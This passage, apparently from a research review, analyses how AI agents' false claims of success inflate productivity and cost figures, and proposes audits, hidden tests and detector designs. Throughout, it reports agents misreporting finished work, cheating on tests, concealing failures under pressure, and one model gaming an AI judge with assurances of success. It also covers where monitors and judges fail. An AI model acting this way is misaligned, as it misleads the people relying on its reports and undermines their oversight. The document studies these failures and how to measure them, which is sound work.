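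He and colleagues estimate that higher complexity and more warnings slow later work, but the measured increases are too small to fully explain why the speed gain faded. Cancelling the gain would take roughly a 3x increase in complexity or a 5x increase in warnings. Another possible reason is that some developers stopped using Cursor. The extra warnings also came largely from having more code. After accounting for each project's growth, He and colleagues found no significant effect of Cursor on warnings, though complexity was still 9% higher.

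A warning isn't a failure, and He and colleagues measured speed by commits and lines added, which are poor measures of finished work. Their results suggest that some of the extra work caused by AI-assisted code comes later, but they can't show how much of it comes from false claims of success.

Bug fixes are more direct evidence of missed failures. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) tracked individual lines of code after merging in 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Later commits changed or removed agent-written and human-written lines at about the same overall rate (an estimated 11% higher for agents, with an interval from 15% lower to 45% higher). But agent-written lines needed corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, at a 49% higher rate (interval 5% to 112%). Within 180 days of merging, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent-written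 lines and 2.7% of human-written ones. People made more than half of the fixes to the agents' lines.

The relative maintenance burden of agent code was about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points of a project's pull requests that were merged without review. This is consistent with skipped checks leaving more maintenance work for later, though projects that skip reviews probably differ in other ways too. Some of the lines counted as human-written may be unmarked AI output, so the true difference between agent and human code could be larger.

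The bug-fix rates amount to 13 extra corrected lines for every 1,000 that agents wrote. Xia and Miller did not measure how much effort each fix took. Those 13 lines could contain a labelling mistake that took five minutes to correct, or a payment fault that took a team a week to find after customers had lost money.

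## How do productivity and cost estimates change once these failures are counted?

In an invented example, an agent that looks almost four times as fast as a person is only 1.6 times as fast once the estimate includes checking, repairs and uncaught failures. If the uncaught failures take up enough time, using the agent can take longer than working by hand. The example is invented because no study has measured all of these on the same set of tasks. Researchers who counted some of them also saw large drops in the agent's measured advantage, in one case from 90x to between 1.1x and 1.4x.

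### Expected human time per task

The average cost of one claimed success was v + f·d·r + f·(1 − d)·L. To get the human time for an average task, multiply that by the share of attempts the agent claims as successes, then add the time spent handling the agent and the time spent on tasks it openly fails:

T = a + (1 − c)H + c·v + c·f·d·r + c·f·(1 − d)·L.

The speedup is H/T.

| Term | Meaning | Example value |
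|---|---|---|
| H | Time to do the task by hand | 120 minutes |
| a | Handling time, such as writing instructions and reading the report | 20 minutes |
| c | Share of attempts that the agent reports as successes | 0.9 |
| v | Time to check one claimed success | 15 minutes |
| f | Share of claimed successes that are false | 0.3 |
| d | Chance that the check catches a false claim | 0.8 |
| r | Time to repair a failure that the check caught | 60 minutes |
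| L | Time that a missed failure eventually costs, whoever spends it | 300 minutes |

The term (1 − c)H assumes that when the agent admits failure, the person does the whole task by hand. T excludes the time an agent runs unattended.

### A worked example

With the illustrative values in the table, the agent reports 90 of every 100 attempts as successes, and 27 of those reports are false. Checking catches about 22 of the 27 and misses about five.

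| What is counted | Minutes per task | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling and openly failed attempts | 20 + 12 | 32 | 3.75x |
| The same, plus checks and immediate repairs | 32 + 13.5 + 13 | 58.5 | 2.05x |
| The same, plus missed failures | 58.5 + 16.2 | 74.7 | 1.6x |
| All costs if nobody checks | 32 + 81 | 113 | 1.06x |
| All costs with checks, if L is 1,500 minutes | 58.5 + 81 | 139.5 | 0.86x |

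Taking every success claim at face value gives the 32 minutes in the first row. A developer who never checks those claims would record the same time, because the other 81 minutes in the fourth row are spent later, possibly by someone else.

Even an agent that never made a false claim would not reach 3.75x if people kept checking its work. With f at zero, T is 45.5 minutes and the speedup is about 2.6x.

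Setting T equal to H gives the false-claim share at which the agent saves no time:

f = (cH − a − cv) / (c(d·r + (1 − d)L)) = 74.5 / 97.2 ≈ 0.77.

More than three quarters of the agent's claims would have to be false before it wasted time. That limit drops to about 33% if nobody checks the claims, and to 24% if a missed failure takes up 1,500 minutes.

Some of the example values are pessimistic. The agent reports 27 of its 37 failures as successes, so φ is 73%, near the top of the 13% to 79% range that Advani found across models. An hour per repair is also long compared with the 13 minutes of recorded activity that Yang and colleagues measured, although that excludes time the user spent reading and thinking. With r at 25 minutes, the speedup would be about 1.8x instead of 1.6x. L matters more than r and has the least evidence behind it.

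### How much checking is worth doing

A check saves time overall when v is less than f·d·(L − r). In the example, the 15-minute check saves time only if more than about 8% of claims are false.

People can also choose how long to check. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) treats the chance of catching an error as something that rises with a worker's effort. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses a specific curve from the theory of searching for hidden objects:

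d = 1 − e^(−v/κ),

where κ is the average time needed to find a failure that is there. If 15 minutes of checking catches 80% of false claims, κ is about 9.3 minutes. The checking time that minimises total cost is then

v = κ·ln(f(L − r)/κ).

For the base case, this gives a best checking time of 19 minutes, which improves T by only about a minute. But when a missed failure adds 1,500 minutes, the best checking time is 36 minutes. The check would then catch about 98% of false claims, and working with the agent would be 1.35 times as fast as working by hand instead of slower. The loss in the last row of the table therefore comes partly from checking too little, given how much time a missed failure adds.

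This result assumes that a longer search eventually finds any failure, but some checks miss certain failures however often they are repeated. Rerunning the tests would never have exposed the misdirected push in r6748.

Lijo's model also predicts that a worker who trusts an agent too much will finish sooner and let more errors through. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs against company filings. The prompt counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. In 30% of the drafts, one figure was wrong. The reviewer let no wrong figures through when told the true rate. When told that the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Using the times in the prompt, the misplaced trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes later. This is weak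 evidence about people, though, because it comes from one AI model following the times in its prompt.

Automated checking could save human time, but d may be low. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated judge monitoring live transaction agents found only about a fifth of the problem patterns. If a 15-minute human check were that poor, T in the example would be 113.5 minutes, almost the same as with no checking. A judge that misses most failures may flag almost nothing, so a low flag rate doesn't show that f is low.

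Cheap software can be better than an AI judge at choosing which runs people should check. Advani trained a simple text classifier on labelled customer-service runs. The tenth of runs it ranked most suspicious contained 72% of the false successes, while the tenth picked by the best AI judge contained 13%. About 7% of success claims in those runs were false. With that f and the example's other values, T is 50.9 minutes if nobody checks, 52.3 if people check everything, and about 43.5 if they check only the flagged tenth. However, the classifier needs labelled examples from the same kind of work. It did much worse when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.

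### Cost per verified success

Correcting for false claims also raises the estimated cost per success. If each attempt costs $4 in computing and the agent claims success 90% of the time, each claimed success costs 4/0.9 = $4.44. Since 30% of those claims are false, each verified success costs 4/(0.9 × 0.7) = $6.35, excluding labour.

Labour usually adds more to the cost than computing does. If a person's time costs $1 a minute, the example comes to $78.70 per task, with $4 for computing and $74.70 for human time, compared with $120 by hand. In this total, people repair the falsely claimed tasks, which then count as finished. In the $6.35 figure, false claims already count as worthless, so adding repair labour to it would charge for them twice.

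*A3D* (2026), which tests agents that design specialised computer hardware, reports cost per success. The simplest set-up cost $2.65 per trial and the most elaborate $7.33. But a set-up between them had the lowest cost per success, $5.43, so the simplest must have succeeded less than half the time. The most elaborate cost $7.58 per success because it added a loop in which a second component checked the work.

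The cost ranking of agents can also depend on what counts as a success. In *Vero* (2026), agents built software projects with machine-checked proofs that the code met its specifications. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting had the highest total bill but the lowest cost per completed project, at $106, compared with $182 to $464 for the other configurations. That makes it preferable for someone who needs a finished project. The two weakest configurations cost the least per specification, at $0.50 and $0.53, because they met the easy ones at low cost.

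Failed attempts can cost more than successful ones, so a company can't find its cost per success by looking only at successful runs. For Claude Opus 4.8, the median unfinished run in *Vero* cost $53, compared with $42 for the median completed run. Some of these amounts are estimates, because runs stopped by the time limit left no final usage record.

Rejected work can also create two costs: the person's rework time and the tokens the agent uses when it tries again. *ACEM* (2026), a cost model for software agents, counts them separately. Including both is correct because the company pays for both.

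### Two equally able agents

Companies that compare agents by their claimed successes may choose the one that hides more of its failures. The earlier formula for f wrote the true success rate as s and assumed that agents report all their real successes. To drop that assumption, let p be the true success rate and let s now be the share of real successes that the agent reports as successes. Then

c = s·p + φ(1 − p).

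Agents A and B both succeed on 58% of tasks and report 98% of those successes. Agent A reports 55% of its failures as successes, while Agent B does so for 20%. Agent A's claimed-success rate is therefore 0.98 × 0.58 + 0.55 × 0.42, or 80%, and Agent B's is 65%. The 15-point gap comes entirely from how they report failures. About 29% of Agent A's success claims are false, compared with 13% of Agent B's.

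With the other values from the worked example, the two agents look like this:

| What is counted | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims at face value | 2.7x | 1.9x |
| All costs, L = 300 minutes | 1.5x | 1.5x |
| All costs, L = 1,500 minutes | 0.9x | 1.2x |

The tie in the second row depends on the assumption that a failure the agent admits takes 120 minutes of human time, while a false claim that a check catches takes only 60. This penalises honesty. If people could also repair the admitted failures in 60 minutes, Agent B would need about 60 minutes of human time per task and Agent A about 69.

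If φ and s are known, the formula can be turned around to recover the true success rate:

p = (c − φ) / (s − φ).

This gives 58% for both agents. The correction applies here because an agent's report can be treated as an unreliable test of its own work. Rogan and Gladen proposed it in 1978 for screening tests, which also miss some cases and raise false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses it for AI judges that grade other models.

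The correction works only if it uses each agent's own φ. Applying the average of 37.5% to both would put Agent A at 70% and Agent B at 46%, widening the false gap from 15 points to 24. The gap widens because the correction divides by s − φ, which is less than one here, so it enlarges any remaining error.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a worse case in real data. Two AI judges graded biology answers from two models, and both judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. A shared correction then gave a confident estimate that favoured the less accurate model.

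An agent's φ may not carry over to new conditions either. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models in plain environments and in versions with added hazards, such as faults and misleading instructions. The share of runs with a false claim of success averaged 27.4% in the plain environments and 61.4% with the hazards combined. These are shares of all runs, so part of the rise comes from more frequent failure. But the six models with the lowest false-success rates in the plain environments had the six largest increases.

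### Which costs a figure already includes

Someone correcting a published figure first has to find out which failures it already counts.

| Figure | What it already includes | What to correct or add | What would count twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed-success rate | No correction for false claims | Multiply by 1 − f, or use φ and s | Doing both |
| Benchmark pass rate | Failures that the tests catch, whatever the agent reports | Subtract passing work that nobody could use | Subtracting the agent's false reports |
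| Task time in a trial | The developer's own checks and early repairs | Add reviewers' time and missed failures | Adding v and r again |
| Self-reported speedup | Failures that the worker noticed | Add missed failures and colleagues' time | Deducting every failure |
| Merged pull requests | Rejections by reviewers | Add review labour and later fixes | Applying the f measured at "Done" |
| Cost per committed line | Code discarded before the commit | Add wages, abandoned sessions and later fixes | Dividing by the survival rate |

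The row for trials causes the most trouble because the recorded time already includes checks and early repairs. In the worked example, a trial that timed developers until they accepted the work would record 58.5 minutes. The right correction adds only the 16.2 minutes for missed failures, which gives a speedup of 1.6x. Counting the checks and early repairs again would raise the total to about 101 minutes and lower the speedup to 1.2x.

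Lijo's earlier proposal for measuring time saved counted rework twice, a mistake Lijo describes in the newer paper. The original metric subtracted the share of drafts that failed to reflect the work of redoing them, although the recorded times already included that work. The result was always too low by that share. If AI saved 40% of the time and 30% of drafts failed, the metric would show a saving of only 10%.

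The same rule applies to the 19% slowdown in METR's 2025 trial. That figure already includes the developers' checks and repairs, so a high rate of false claims is no reason to increase it. It still lacks the difference in later failures between work done with and without AI. If AI led to three more missed failures per hundred tasks and each took five hours to resolve, the correction would add nine minutes per task.

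The formula for T adds up expected minutes, so a correction in minutes should be added to an estimate of total hours. METR's 19% describes the typical proportional change in task time and gives long tasks no extra weight. Lijo reanalysed the data and estimated that total hours rose by 24%, with a 95% confidence interval from just above 0% to 53%.

Baumann and colleagues' cost per committed line already excludes discarded code from its denominator, so dividing it by the 59% of agent-written lines that survived would exclude that code twice.

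### Corrections in the agent's favour

Work done by hand has missed failures too. If 5% of such tasks contain a missed failure that later takes 300 minutes to repair, working by hand takes an average of 135 minutes per task, including those repairs. The agent's total also rises slightly, because people still do the tasks it openly fails, and the estimated speedup goes from 1.6x to about 1.8x. If L is 1,500 minutes instead, counting missed failures in manual work changes the estimate from 0.86x, which is slower than a person, to 1.3x, which is faster.

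The estimate should therefore count the difference in missed failures. Lijo applies this to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which consultants worked on a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. GPT-4 saved 11.5 minutes per answer but added 24.5 wrong answers per hundred, so it saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer later took less than about 47 minutes (11.5/0.245). Counting all 40 wrong answers per hundred against GPT-4 would have lowered that limit to 29 minutes, even though people working alone also got 15.5 wrong.

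Failed attempts can also leave useful work behind. In *AutoBuddy* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated workplace, 1,351 of 2,483 failed task executions earned partial credit. The formula already accounts for this when a check catches a false claim, since repair takes half as long as starting again, but not when the agent admits failure. If half of the admitted failures left half the work usable, T would fall by three minutes. Partial credit doesn't translate directly into time saved, though, because someone has to understand the unfinished work before continuing it.

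Agents can also revise their work after a second model reviews it. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that one round of review and revision gave 62.7% accuracy at $0.47 per trial, and two rounds gave 65.6% at $0.61. The second round raised the computing cost per success from about $0.75 to $0.93. Each additional success cost about $5, but in the worked example each false claim takes an average of 108 minutes to repair, so the second round would be well worth paying for. It doesn't help every model, however. Accuracy rose from 59.5% to 70.2% for Qwen3.7-Max and fell from 60.7% to 58.3% for Kimi K2.7 Code.

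Task selection can also hide productivity gains. In METR's later trial, developers held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Nobody has measured both this bias and the cost of missed failures in the same group of developers.

### Published estimates that count failures

The formula in Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, is close to the one above. GDPval is OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks from 44 occupations. On its 220 public tasks, experts needed an average of 404 minutes and GPT-5 about 4.5, which makes GPT-5 look 90 times as fast. But an expert needed 109 minutes to review a draft, and graders preferred GPT-5's work to the expert's only 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the task in every other case, the expected time is

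4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

and the speedup is 1.12x. The cost advantage falls from 474x to 1.18x.

If the expert instead keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, the speedup is 1.39x. Retrying saves time only when drafts succeed often enough to make up for the time spent reviewing them. GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, slowed experts to 0.87x their unaided speed with one attempt and 0.46x with repeated attempts.

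The GPT-5 result uses a strict standard, since a draft can be usable without beating an expert's work. When other experts rated the losing drafts, they called only about 29% bad or catastrophic. If experts redid only those, the speedup with one attempt would be about 2.2x. Lijo calculates that the speedup must lie between 1.12x and 3.56x, depending on how much repair the drafts need. Review alone takes 27% as long as doing the task, so even a perfect model that answered instantly could not exceed a 3.7x speedup unless review became faster.

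In other respects the estimate may be too generous to AI. It assumes that reviewers catch every unsatisfactory draft and, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge, leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. But it also leaves out the time people spend reviewing human work and the chance that the human's version is bad, and counting either would favour AI.

In 2025, Anthropic estimated from Claude conversations that AI could raise US labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points a year over the next decade. In January 2026, it corrected the estimate by multiplying each task's time savings by Claude's success rate on that task. The estimate fell to 1.2 points based on use of the Claude app, and to 1.0 based on use through its programming interface, which mostly comes from businesses.

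This correction assumes that a failed task saves no time, but a failure reported as success can also add work. Anthropic measures savings as the logarithm of the speedup, so multiplying by the success rate is equivalent to raising the speedup to the power of that rate. In the worked example, a successful attempt takes 20 minutes of handling instead of 120 minutes of work, which is a 6x speedup, but only 63% of attempts actually succeed. Anthropic's method would give 6^0.63, or about 3.1x, while counting all the time spent gives 1.6x. Anthropic notes that scaling by the success rate makes more sense if workers use AI only for the parts of a task it does well.

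The success rates may be too high because Anthropic had Claude judge from each conversation whether the task had succeeded. As with the SWE-chat ratings, a user who believes a false claim looks satisfied. The rates may also be too low for current models, since the conversations date from November 2025 and mostly involved Claude Sonnet 4.5.

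## Which measurement designs correct for false success claims?

Correcting a productivity figure requires measuring f, the share of claimed successes that are false, on the same work that the figure counts. The most dependable way is to check a random sample of each agent's claims. Hidden tests, expert reviews and the other designs below each catch some failures and miss others, so the best choice depends on which failures would do the most harm.

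### Hidden tests and end-state checks

An evaluator can ignore the agent's report and examine the result, by running tests the agent never saw or by comparing the final state of a database with the correct one. Once someone has written the check, applying it to each further attempt takes little more than computing time.

Hiding the tests prevents agents from exploiting them. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave agents tests that contradicted their instructions, so an agent could pass only by breaking the instructions. Hiding the tests cut such passes to nearly zero, but agents also did worse on legitimate tasks. Their legitimate performance recovered when they could read the tests but not change them, though they could still write code that recognised a particular test.

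An end-state check misses misconduct that still produces the correct final state. Advani cites Cao and colleagues (2026), who found procedural violations, such as skipping a required policy check, in 27% to 78% of the successes reported on a customer-service benchmark.

The check must also examine the version that people will use. In one of Yang and colleagues' sessions, an agent pushed a fix and reported that it was "already on that PR". The branch contained the fix, but the pull request had merged more than an hour before the agent wrote the fix. A check of the branch would have passed, although the merged code lacked it.

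Faulty checks can make agents look worse than they are. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) examined one agent's failures on a data-engineering benchmark and traced some of them to errors in the benchmark. Other agents might expose different errors, but each full run takes several days and costs hundreds of dollars. A fair audit samples both passes and failures, because auditing only failures can only raise a score and auditing only passes can only lower it.

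### Blinded expert review

Experts can judge whether work is usable and assess qualities that tests leave out. They need to review human work too, without knowing whether a human or an agent produced each piece. METR's maintainer study did this so that the maintainers' general strictness would not count against the agents.

The main drawback of expert review is the time it takes. At half an hour per solution, reviewing 100 agent solutions and 100 human ones takes 100 hours. Having a second reviewer check some of the solutions would show how much of the rejection rate comes from disagreement between reviewers. Reviewers who only read the code can still miss faults that appear when it runs, and no review at the time of acceptance can find a failure that depends on later events.

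### Transcript checks

A transcript check compares the agent's report with the record of its actions. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines a report as deceptive if an evaluator would score the task as a success from the report but as a failure from the record, whatever the agent intended.

Software can do part of this comparison without a language model. In OverclaimBench, it searches the tool output for text from each file. But a transcript check can't show whether the work is good. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the transcript contradicted fewer than a third of the false completion claims.

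Checking free-form claims usually requires a model. Yang and colleagues compared their detector, FaithDetector, with the model it is built on, GPT-6 Astra, on 2,356 claims from 409 reports. For the comparison, they gave GPT-6 Astra only a plain prompt, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

| Result on unfaithful claims | FaithDetector | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of alarms that were right) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
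| Recall (share of unfaithful claims caught) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Unfaithful claims missed, estimated from these rates | About 63 | About 195 |
| False alarms, estimated from these rates | About 42 | About 78 |

In one report, an agent claimed that a list had "infinite scroll", meaning it loads more entries as the user scrolls down. FaithDetector detected that the code used a "Load more" button instead, while the plain prompt flagged no clear error. Yang and colleagues had accepted the claim about an installer's lock file, but FaithDetector wrongly flagged it.

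FaithDetector's precision would be lower for an agent that made a smaller share of unfaithful claims. About a fifth of the claims in the test were unfaithful. If only 5% were, and the detector's false positive and false negative rates stayed the same, about a third of its alarms would be false.

Yang and colleagues recommend scoring an agent's report separately from its work. An evaluation could compare three reports on the same record of work, one overstated, one accurate and one that hedges everything. All three should receive the same credit for the task but different credit for reporting. Without the hedged report, an agent could earn a perfect reporting score by claiming nothing.

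### Models that check other models

Confident wording in a false success claim can sway AI judges. Advani tested five judges on customer-service runs with several prompts, and the best judge reached an AUROC of 0.64. AUROC is the chance that a judge ranks a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Three of the judges rated runs with confident wording 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs with an admission of failure, whatever the real outcome.

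Removing the closing message helped only a little, and giving judges the full task specification didn't help the best judge. In AppWorld, where the judges saw only a list of the agent's actions, they tended to treat a long list as a sign of success.

These judges are much older than GPT-6 Astra, and they rated whole runs instead of looking up each claim, so FaithDetector's better results don't contradict Advani's. But newer judges may still miss some cases. When Zhong and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 to look for cheating, the models caught 86% to 89% of it on short programming problems but only 42% to 65% on larger software projects. In one case, an agent preferred an outdated setting that its task was to replace, and Opus 4 accepted its excuse of "backward compatibility".

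Asking the same judge several times doesn't reliably help. A majority vote of independent answers improves accuracy only if the judge is right more than half the time on that kind of session. If it is right only 30% of the time, the vote will be wrong more often than a single answer. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of web-browsing agents in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of sessions, but only 18% to 48% among the longest.

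Yang and colleagues describe a model that was optimised against a judge to simulate software environments and learned to add assurances of success to its output. Its scores from the judge rose, but its accuracy didn't. A company that rewards agents for passing an automated check should therefore keep a human audit that doesn't affect the reward.

### Planted defects and impossible tasks

When researchers plant the defects themselves, they know what a review should find. Before running any agents on OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues listed every file and line needed to find each defect. They confirmed that a model given only the relevant files reported the defect, that it stopped reporting it once they removed the defect, and that all the listed files were necessary. This takes a lot of work, which helps explain why the benchmark has only five scenarios.

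A company could use the same idea to test its own checkers. Suppose it mixes 20 reports it knows are false into the normal review queue, and the reviewers catch 16. That puts d, the chance that a check catches a false claim, at about 80%, with a margin of roughly 18 points. If the reviewers also found 40 false claims that weren't planted, the true number of those is probably around 50. This works only if the planted false reports are as hard to spot as the real ones.

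Evaluators can use impossible tasks to measure φ, the share of failures that an agent reports as successes. Every attempt at such a task fails, so φ is the share of attempts that the agent reports as successes, and evaluators don't have to identify the failures first. Guo and colleagues created 200 such tasks with broken tools, missing files or files that lacked the answer. When 11 models had to answer a question about a file they couldn't open, the share of runs in which they didn't admit the problem ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-k2. An agent that said it had simulated an answer counted as honest.

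These rates may not apply to ordinary work. An agent that receives an error message has clear evidence of failure, while one whose own tests missed a bug does not. Small changes in the set-up also matter. On Zhong and colleagues' short problems with contradictory tests, a strict prompt cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%. On larger projects, letting it stop and ask for human help cut cheating from 54% to 9%. These figures measure cheating rather than φ, because an agent that edits a test and admits it is still counted as cheating.

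An evaluator needs matched tasks to separate the effect of the set-up from the agent's usual behaviour. *AgentDecept* (2026) has 477 task variants that put the agent under pressure, each paired with a control that doesn't. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) also varies the pressure, for instance by making the request urgent or asking the agent to conceal a failure, but it uses different tasks for each condition, so a difference between conditions could come from the tasks rather than the pressure.

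Some tasks designed to be impossible turn out to be possible. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) removed tools that seemed essential, but each of eight models still completed between 223 and 678 of the tasks correctly. Counting those success claims as false would have made φ too high. Zhong and colleagues screened their larger tasks by running the original human fix and an empty change against the altered tests, which both should have failed. They discarded every task where either passed, which removed 8.8% of one type of task and 3.4% of another.

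### Following accepted work

Only follow-up can find failures that every earlier check missed. A study has to follow each piece of work for the same length of time, because code accepted in January has had longer to fail by June than code accepted in May. It also needs to link each repair to the original task and record the hours the repair took, which Xia and Miller's count of bug fixes over 180 days did not do.

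In short studies, early enthusiasm can also look like a lasting gain. *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* notes that a four-week study can show only a four-week effect. It cites Liu and colleagues (2026), who analysed more than 300,000 AI-authored commits and found that more than 15% introduced at least one quality issue. Nearly a quarter of those issues stayed in the code long-term.

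A six-month follow-up delays the result, and developers may be using different models by then. It also misses faults that nobody has noticed by the end. The study must follow human work for the same period.

### A random audit, step by step

1. List every attempt in the period, including those the agent reported as failures and those that ended without a report.
2. Write down what counts as success for each task before looking at any results.
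3. Draw a random sample of the claimed successes. Choosing suspicious ones, or ones that users complained about, would make f look too high.
4. Have someone who didn't do the work check the result itself, preferably before reading the agent's report.
5. Divide the number of false claims by the number checked to estimate f.
6. Multiply the total number of claimed successes by 1 − f.

If 30 of 100 audited claims are false, f is 30%. The 95% margin is

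1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 0.09,

or 9 points either way. A company with 1,000 claimed successes would therefore have about 700 real ones, and plausibly between 610 and 790. At 15 minutes each, the 100 checks take 25 hours. Halving the margin would take 400 checks.

The margin is valid only if the tasks are independent, but tasks from the same project often fail together. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 40 projects with 10 tasks each. Treating the tasks as independent produced at least one false difference between the systems in 18.8% of simulations. Grouping the tasks by project in the analysis reduced this to 3.5%.

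An auditor should also fix the sample size in advance or use a method designed for repeated checks, rather than keep checking the result and stop when it looks decisive. In another of Ameur and colleagues' simulations, ordinary 95% intervals were recalculated after every attempt, and all of them contained the true value in only 53.5% of cases.

Auditors can check risky claims more often if every claim has a known chance of selection. Suppose a detector flags 100 of 1,000 claims. An auditor checks half of the flagged claims and finds 30 false, then checks a twentieth of the other 900 and finds 2 false. Each false claim found in the flagged group stands for two, and each one found in the other group stands for 20. The estimate is 60 + 40 = 100 false claims, so f is 10%. Ignoring the unflagged claims would give 6%, and pooling the 95 checks without weights would give 34%.

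### Adding the reported failures

Agents sometimes finish a task but report that they failed, so auditing only claimed successes can miss real work. Agent A in the earlier comparison succeeds on 58% of tasks, but such an audit would find successes on only about 57%, because the agent reports the rest as failures. A cautious agent would report many more of its successes as failures, so the audit would make it look worse than it is.

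Auditing both kinds of report also gives φ and s, the share of real successes that the agent reports. The earlier correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for AI judges, can then estimate the true success rate p for attempts that nobody has checked. With q as the share of attempts that the agent reports as successes, the result for Agent A is

p = (q − φ) / (s − φ) = (0.80 − 0.55) / (0.98 − 0.55) ≈ 0.58.

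This correction is useful for extending an audit to next month's attempts if φ and s haven't changed, but it is a poor substitute for new checks. Suppose an auditor estimates φ from 100 failures, s from 100 successes, and q from 1,000 reports. Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a margin of about 12 points on p. Checking 200 random attempts and counting the successes gives a margin of about 7 points. The agent's reports add little here because it claims success after most of its failures.

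Auditors can predict the outcome of every attempt from easily collected information, such as an AI judge's verdict and the length of the session, then use the audited attempts to measure how far off the predictions are on average. If the predicted success rate averages 80% but is 22 points too high on a random audited sample, the corrected estimate is 58%. Ameur and colleagues show that this method is right on average even when the predictions are bad. In one simulation with a random audit of 12% of attempts, the method's average error was about two percentage points.

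### Separate audits for each agent and trial arm

Applying the same correction to every agent can reverse their ranking, as in Fiedler's biology comparison, because agents fail in different ways and some failures are easier to detect. Ameur and colleagues simulated four agents and corrected all their success rates with the same pair of judge error rates. The corrected rates were off by up to 24.5 points, and the ranking was wrong in all 250 repetitions. With random audits of each agent, the largest bias was below 0.3 points.

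Applying the same correction to two models can rank them wrongly even when the judges' error rates for them are not significantly different. Fiedler found this with two models whose real accuracy in mathematics differed by only 0.3 points. The shared correction put the slightly better model 6 to 9 points behind, with intervals that excluded a tie.

A trial that compares workers with and without AI should measure the rate of false claims separately in each group. Suppose workers with AI report 1,300 finished tasks and those without report 1,000, an apparent gain of 30%. Audits find that 30% of the claims are false in the AI group and 5% in the other, so the real totals are 910 and 950. Applying the average rate to both groups would reduce both totals by the same proportion and leave the 30% gain unchanged.

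With 100 claims audited in each group, the AI total could be between about 790 and 1,030. This audit would show that the 30% gain is wrong but not which group really finished more. The auditors also shouldn't know which group produced the work, or they may check the AI group's claims more strictly.

### Comparing trial designs

The results of a randomized trial also depend on what researchers randomize and who chooses the tasks.

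| Design choice | Quality | Dropout | Parallel agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomize tasks | The same people work with and without AI, so differences in skill largely cancel | People may withhold or abandon tasks that they might have to do without AI | Overlapping tasks make it hard to assign minutes to each one |
| Randomize people | The groups may differ in skill by chance, so the trial needs more people | People who rely on AI may refuse to join or may quit | Researchers can divide total hours by total verified output |
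| Randomize models | Everyone has AI, so the trial can't compare AI with no AI | People have less reason to refuse | One model may let people supervise more agents, which becomes part of its effect |
| Fix the tasks | One check can cover everybody's work | People can't withhold tasks, but they can still quit | Researchers can set rules for how many agents people run |
| Let people choose tasks | Each task needs its own standard, often from a project's reviewers | People can choose tasks to suit their preferences | The tasks reflect real use, including work that overlaps |

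METR's second developer experiment lost both people and tasks in this way. METR notes that assigning each person to use AI on all tasks or none would reduce selection bias in the tasks but worsen it in the people, and would make an effect harder to detect. It suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more people agree to work without AI.

Researchers should count abandoned tasks, and the hours spent on them, in the group to which the tasks were assigned. They also have to choose between active human time, which measures labour, and elapsed time, which measures how soon the result is ready. Both are hard to divide among tasks when one person runs several agents, but dividing the whole day's working time by the number of verified tasks avoids the problem. For example, a developer who supervises three agents for an eight-hour day and finishes six verified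 tasks spends an average of 80 minutes of labour per task.

None of these choices fully captures the burden on colleagues. *Twelve Ways* cites Feiyang Xu and colleagues (2025), who found that AI raised the output of less experienced developers, while senior developers reviewed 6.5% more code and became 19% less productive. If both groups in a trial share the same reviewers, the extra review work slows both groups, so the slowdown doesn't show up when they are compared. Randomizing whole teams would avoid this but would require many more participants.

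### What a study should report

Readers can correct a productivity figure only if the study publishes the numbers needed to do so. Fiedler recommends that evaluations with AI judges report whether the results are corrected, how often the judge is wrong for each model, and what the margins of error cover. Studies of agents should also report at least the following items, shown here separately for each agent and trial group in an invented study of 1,000 attempts.

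| Item | What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed success | Attempts that the agent reported as complete | 768 of the 960 attempts with a final report |
| Verified success | Share that passed an independent check, who checked, and the margin | 58%, from 200 random human checks, ±7 points |
| Checking time | Human minutes per claim, including true claims | 15 minutes |
| Repair time | Human minutes per failure caught, including colleagues' time | 60 minutes |
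| Length of follow-up | Time from acceptance to the last check for failures, and what it found | 180 days, 9 later repairs, 45 hours |
| Missing or abandoned attempts | Number, reason, and time spent | 40 attempts without a final report, 30 hours |

The success rate across the 1,000 attempts was between 56%, if all 40 missing attempts failed, and 60%, if they all succeeded. This range does not account for the audit's margin of error.
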